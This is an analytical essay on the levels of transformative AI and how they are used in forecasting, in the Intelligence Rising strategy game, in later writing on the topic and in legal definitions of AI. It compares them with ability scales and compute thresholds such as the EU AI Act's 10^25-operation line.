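A distribution over levels gives more information than a yes-or-no forecast. If the panel had been asked in 2026 only whether AI would reach level 8 by 2040, it would have answered 70%. That answer would have left out the 11% chance of level 10, the outcome that would matter most if it happened. Another group could also answer 70% while thinking level 10 impossible.

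But this extra information is much less useful if nobody can ever check whether it was right. The panel's forecasts about software show why scoring is useful. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was close to the year-end forecast with more than seven months left.

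The institute can score these forecasts against METR's figures. If the best result for the year were 6 hours, someone who forecast 5 hours would score better than someone who forecast 3.4. One surprise wouldn't prove that the lower forecast was unreasonable, but if panellists' forecasts were repeatedly too low, they could see that they were underestimating AI and adjust.

The experts' forecast of 35% for level 9 or above can't be checked clearly, because people in 2040 may disagree about whether the world is at level 8 or level 9, depending on which they expected. The prizes for good explanations don't help much, because a persuasive explanation can support a bad forecast.

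The institute could partly solve these problems by asking panellists every year which level AI has *already* reached. Their answers would show how much of the disagreement about 2040 comes from reading the scale differently, and would make it harder to move the boundaries later without anyone noticing. The institute could also give more weight to the Richter forecasts of people who do well on questions with clear answers. Among the public, though, Murphy and colleagues found only weak correlations between past accuracy and how much AI progress people expected. Until track records of accuracy are longer, the panel's forecasts on Silver's scale are better evidence of what informed people expect than of what will happen.

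## Use of the levels in governance research and policy

So far, people have used the levels of transformative AI mainly for planning. A forecaster who is unsure how much AI will change society can spread probability over several levels, and a legislator has to decide which systems a rule covers. A planner who wants to rehearse one possible future has to choose a level and suppose that AI reaches it. The fullest example of planning with the levels is probably a strategy game.

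### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race between governments and companies to build radically transformative AI, the highest of the three levels. Ross Gruetzemacher designed it with Shahar Avin, James Fox and others, starting from an exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three of the designers learned from running 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

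Usually 8 to 12 people play, in teams of two or three. Some teams act as the governments of the United States and China, and others as technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn represents two years. Every team decides which AI research to pursue and chooses up to two policy actions, from proposing a treaty to nationalising a company. Teams can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, rolling dice where the outcome is uncertain. New AI products also create problems, such as disinformation and unemployment, which the players can try to reduce.

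Research in the game follows a "technology tree", a chart of which inventions depend on which. The tree has one lane for AI that models language and the world, and another for AI that learns to act in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a single AI agent that pursues goals. It can instead build "comprehensive AI services", the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of many specialised systems that together could do what an AGI could. Both count as radically transformative AI. A final dice roll helps determine whether the system is safe.

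Gruetzemacher and colleagues preferred the term "radically transformative AI" to "AGI" because it is more general, and the more general term suits the game. Suppose a company automates research, office work and weapons design with thousands of separate AI services, none of which could do another's job. Its rivals would have as much to fear as if it had built an AGI, but the company would not have finished a race that ended only with AGI. In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the top level. These players feared that a rival would dominate the world and impose its values, and it hardly mattered to them whether the rival had one AI system or thousands.

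The designers also suggest that their term is "perhaps more specifically defined" than AGI, which is doubtful because the top level has no numerical threshold. The game works anyway because the designers decided which two systems would count, so players never have to judge whether an invention will change the world as much as the steam engine did.

The lower levels have a smaller role. The 2024 paper describes the middle and top levels but doesn't mention narrowly transformative AI, although players can develop autonomous weapons, a standard example of it, in the game. In a typical game, global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that AI could be dramatically destabilising before anyone builds radically transformative AI. They may well be right, but the game is weak evidence for this because they designed it so that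 companies would outpace governments that didn't act early.

None of the teams delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered them that choice in almost every game and many players already knew about AI risk. This is worrying, but real leaders might behave differently, because teams often reached radically transformative AI on the last turn, when waiting could mean losing the game and recklessness could not hurt anyone.

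### How later writers used the levels

Even the people who proposed the levels have found it hard to separate AI's effects from its abilities. Early in their paper on the game, Gruetzemacher and colleagues associate radically transformative AI with changes like those farming and steam power caused. In the conclusion, they equate it with AI "rivalling or exceeding human-level intelligence". Under the second description, a human-level system would qualify even if laws kept it out of nearly every job. A collection of narrow services that remade the economy might not qualify, though the designers had chosen the term partly to include them.

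The evaluation organisation METR mixed up the levels. In a short background note, *AGI*, METR writes that "transformative AI" emphasises change comparable to the industrial revolution, and cites Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*. This first version of their paper reserves change of that size for *radically* transformative AI. METR's sentence correctly describes a common use of the term, since it is close to Karnofsky's definition, but the cited paper was written to separate this meaning from a weaker one.

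Convergence Analysis combines the levels differently. It quotes the final definition of the middle level, transformative AI, and writes a similar one, but uses the agricultural and industrial revolutions as benchmarks. AI that changed life as much as electricity did would fit the wording of its definition but fall short of those benchmarks. The difference matters because the organisation wants to plan for transformative AI that arrives within a few years, and the two sizes of change would call for different plans.

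Part of the confusion arises because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone replaced the paper's online text twice, but writers still cite it as a 2019 paper. Convergence Analysis, for example, gives that year for a definition that the first version did not contain.

The Centre for Future Generations also cites the first version, but describes three levels of transformation: AI could affect one economic sector, affect all sectors, or redefine the measures of human progress. This is nearly right, though warfare, the best-known example of the lowest level, is not an economic sector. The first version named only two levels, but suggested subdividing the lower one by whether AI mainly affected a single sector or most of society.

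After describing the levels, the Centre used Dafoe's broader definition instead. This was reasonable because its report was about whether AI deserved the attention it was getting from policymakers. Change on the scale of either electricity or the industrial revolution would justify that attention, so the Centre didn't need to say which it expected.

Other recent work combines the transformative and radically transformative levels, though not necessarily with Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme in mind. Makrehchi compares AI to the industrial revolution and calls AI a new general purpose technology, citing mechanisation and electrification as parallels. His argument is mainly about which workers lose out and how governments can help them, so the exact size of the change may not matter much to it.

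*From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers how AI might develop beyond human level, raises a harder problem for the levels. It suggests that human-level AI may lead to a series of transformative changes, through AI-enabled breakthroughs in many areas of science and technology, rather than a single step change. Suppose there were five such changes in twenty years, each about as large as the one electricity brought. Each would be on the middle level, but together they might amount to another industrial revolution. The definitions apply to an "AI technology or application", so the level would depend on whether people counted five technologies or one.

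### Terms for studying AI and terms for regulating it

How much these mix-ups matter depends on what a definition is for. Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI distinguishes three purposes: helping engineers build AI, helping social scientists study its effects, and helping regulators specify what a rule covers.

Maas thinks terms based on social impact are particularly suitable for studying AI's effects. Researchers can use them without first settling which technical approach will succeed or whether a machine really thinks. The terms also direct researchers to historical precedents, such as the spread of earlier general purpose technologies, for lessons about the political and economic conditions for governing AI.

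The precedents can mislead policymakers about timing. A minister who hears that AI is "like electricity" might reasonably expect the change to take forty years, because electricity took about that long to raise factory productivity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose electricity to illustrate how broad a change could be, not how long it would take.

Maas also considers impact-based terms relatively obscure outside academic debate. This is true of "radically transformative AI" but less true of "transformative AI", because companies have used the word "transformative" freely. Courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, and Maas warns that they might not read "transformative AI" as experts do. For example, a judge who looked up how businesses use the phrase could conclude that a law on transformative AI covered software for approving loans.

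For regulators, the most serious drawback of these terms is that people may only be able to apply them in retrospect. But Maas writes that regulation usually works better when it focuses on AI's social impacts or capabilities rather than on technical definitions. These points are compatible if a law aims to address impacts but is triggered by something officials can check. For example, food law aims to prevent illness, and inspectors enforce it by measuring refrigerator temperatures.

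### The levels as legal definitions

Jonas Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) derives six requirements for legal definitions, mostly from EU and American law, and finds that existing definitions of "AI" fail the most important ones. The table applies the same requirements to the levels of transformative AI, for a hypothetical law meant to prevent serious harm.

| Requirement | Narrowly transformative AI | Transformative AI (the middle level) | Radically transformative AI |
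|---|---|---|---|
| Not overinclusive: leaves out what needs no regulation | Fails, because the change can be trivial | Fails, because the change can be harmless | Debatable, because even helpful change this large may need rules |
| Not underinclusive: covers what does need regulation | Fails, because it omits reversible harms | Fails, because it also omits harms in one domain | Fails, because it omits most dangerous systems |
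| Precise: settles whether a case qualifies | Fails, because a domain can be any size | Fails, because "most important aspects of life" is vague | Fails, because "radical" has no number |
| Understandable: people without expertise can apply it | Debatable | Debatable, because the word has looser uses | Debatable, though the historical comparison is familiar |
| Practicable: officials can decide with little effort and ordinary information | Fails | Fails | Fails |
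| Flexible: survives technical progress | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The levels are overinclusive because they measure the size of a change and not whether it is good or bad. An AI system that permanently improved weather forecasting could be narrowly transformative, and few people would want to restrict it. The levels are also underinclusive because they require practically irreversible change. Suppose criminals used an AI system to empty a million bank accounts, and the banks repaid the money and closed the security hole within a year. Society would not have changed irreversibly, but a law against serious harm ought to cover the system.

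A law that used these definitions literally would contain a loophole. Narrowly transformative change stays mainly in one domain, so a rule for "narrowly transformative AI" would no longer apply to a system whose effects spread to the rest of society. To close the loophole, the law would have to cover "narrowly transformative AI or above".

Precision matters more in court than in forecasting. A forecaster can give a borderline system a 60% chance of reaching the middle level, but Schuett points out that courts ultimately have to make yes-or-no decisions. Schuett quotes an American ruling from 1926 that a law is invalid if ordinary people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". If a law used the middle level, a company would have little choice but to guess whether its software would irreversibly change most important aspects of life.

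The levels are flexible because they don't mention any technique. A definition from 2022 would apply equally to language models and to methods not yet invented. A small complication is that extremity is relative to the period, so faster economic growth could change the meaning of a law that uses the levels, even if nobody amended it.

Maas also mentions the demand that people be able to tell whether a model falls under a definition before its developer releases it, and ideally before the developer builds it. Otherwise a company can't know its duties in time to carry them out, and a regulator can't prevent harm. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's move from AI that "leads to" change to AI with the "potential" for it doesn't solve this problem, because people then have to forecast the change instead of waiting for it. The forecast also has to cover much more than the model. In their 2019 version,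 Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that whether widespread surveillance suppresses dissent depends more on politics than on technology. A developer that tests how well its software recognises faces still can't test how the next government will use it.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends that each element of a legal definition correspond to something observable or documented, such as whether a system learns. It also recommends examples and explicit exceptions to prevent disputes about borderline cases. A legislator could apply this to the lowest level by stating that it includes autonomous weapons and mass face recognition but excludes medical note-taking. That would be a much better law, but the list would determine what it covered, so the legislator could delete the term "narrowly transformative AI" without losing anything. The result would be close to Schuett's proposal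 to regulate particular technical approaches, applications and capabilities according to the risks they pose.

### Levels of ability and thresholds in law

Scales of ability come closer to meeting these requirements because people can test individual systems. The best known is *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It compares AI with skilled adults:

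| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as 50% of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least as good as 90% |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as 99% |
| Superhuman | Better than all of them |

"Levels of AGI" grades narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program can be superhuman without being an AGI. It classes the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI".

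Other researchers have produced a numerical score that covers ten areas of human thinking. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The models scored high in mathematics and general knowledge but low in speed and in storing long-term memories. Nobody could grade the social impact of GPT-4 and GPT-5 separately in this way, because their effects overlap with each other and with those of rival models, and depend on how millions of people use them.

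But the scores can't replace a measure of impact. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4, but that doesn't mean it changed society twice as much. Convergence Analysis suggests that the Competent level plausibly corresponds to the threshold for transformative AI, because the DeepMind researchers wrote that reaching it "may precipitate rapid social change". That change might not follow, because employers might make little use of such AI.

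Ability levels are also ambiguous. Researchers at DeepMind called ChatGPT an early kind of general intelligence, but "The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence" reports that most experts still class it as narrow intelligence. The terms can also lead regulators to overlook important systems. Maas points out that dangerous abilities can appear in AI that is neither general nor human-like, so a regulator who waited for AGI might ignore a specialised program for designing viruses.

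Some lawmakers have therefore used cruder measures. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Regulators presume that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer can dispute this, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold.

A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. A common rule of thumb for language models is

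operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are pieces of text, typically short words or parts of words. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the line. No one could do a similar calculation for "practically irreversible change".

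Lawmakers use compute thresholds as a proxy for risk, but the proxy can become less reliable over time. If training became twice as efficient every year, after three years a developer could build an equally capable model with an eighth of the computation. Maas gives a precedent from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers". The initial threshold was 195 million operations per second, and officials had to update it six times within a decade as ordinary computers improved.

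Lawmakers could instead use abilities to define which models a law covers. One proposal would cover models that are more capable than the most advanced existing ones. This rule would adapt automatically to progress, but it would stop covering a dangerous model as soon as better models overtook that model. A fixed list of dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, would avoid that problem, but regulators would have to anticipate each danger and find a reliable test for it.

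| Classification | When people can apply it to a system | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | After training, by testing | Narrow but dangerous systems; how widely people use AI |
| Compute threshold | Before training | Efficient models; small systems |
| List of dangerous abilities | After training, by testing | Dangers that nobody listed |
| Level of impact | Beforehand only as a forecast; otherwise after its effects appear | Serious harms that people can reverse |

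Levels of impact have an advantage when many modest systems together have large effects. Face-recognition software, for example, performs only one task, and training it takes far fewer than 10^25 operations. Rules based on a model's size or general ability would therefore not cover its use for mass surveillance, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale does include.

Impact levels are also more useful for policies that don't concern particular models. A finance ministry deciding how to pay for pensions if wages fall needs to know how much of the economy might change and how soon, rather than how many operations a company used in training.

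### The case for the levels as planning tools

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone never proposed their levels as legal triggers, so it is arguably unfair to judge them as such. In the final version, they say that the levels are meant to help researchers, planners and decision-makers understand possible futures, prepare for them and allocate resources. In 2019 they conceded that their distinction might be "crude" and that people could only hypothesise about which systems would belong to which level.

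Using the levels for scenario planning answers most of the objections based on Schuett's requirements. In scenario planning, people prepare for futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely. The oil company Shell made the method famous when it handled the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. A planner doesn't have to prove that AI will reach a given level, because the scenario assumes that it has. The designers of Intelligence Rising made the same kind of assumption when they declared the top of their technology tree radically transformative.

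In governance work, even vague levels can raise different questions. If AI permanently changed only warfare, diplomats would need new arms-control treaties, but schools could carry on unchanged. A change as broad as electricity's would also require governments to rethink training, taxes and competition law. If AI did nearly all economically useful work, governments would have to decide how people should get an income and who should control the systems. A government that prepared only for radically transformative AI might neglect the middle level, which particularly worried Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone.

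The reply is weaker when applied to conversation, which the levels were supposed to make clearer. METR and Convergence Analysis both wrote introductions to the subject, where clear terms should help most, and both blurred the line between change on the scale of electricity and change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Two examples don't show that the levels usually fail, and both organisations were also following Karnofsky's older use of "transformative AI". But "transformative AI" was a poor name for the middle level because it already had a well-known meaning. "Broadly transformative AI" would have been harder to confuse with the top level.

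The evidence from the game is more encouraging, though limited. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players' beliefs could change a lot, and that playing made it easier to discuss dramatic changes that might otherwise seem too speculative in a professional setting. They describe these as the impressions of the facilitators, who had also designed the game. In most games, at least some of the players worked on AI or were training to do so. Nobody compared groups who raced towards "radically transformative AI" with groups who raced towards "AGI", so the benefits may have come from spending several hours in a simulated crisis rather than from the term used for the goal.

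Regulators could use the levels to check whether their thresholds are working. A government might impose duties on developers whose systems pass thresholds for computation and dangerous abilities, then review every two years whether AI was close to irreversibly changing policing, warfare or the wider economy. If cheap surveillance software had begun to change policing in this way but was far below every threshold, the government would know that it needed another rule.
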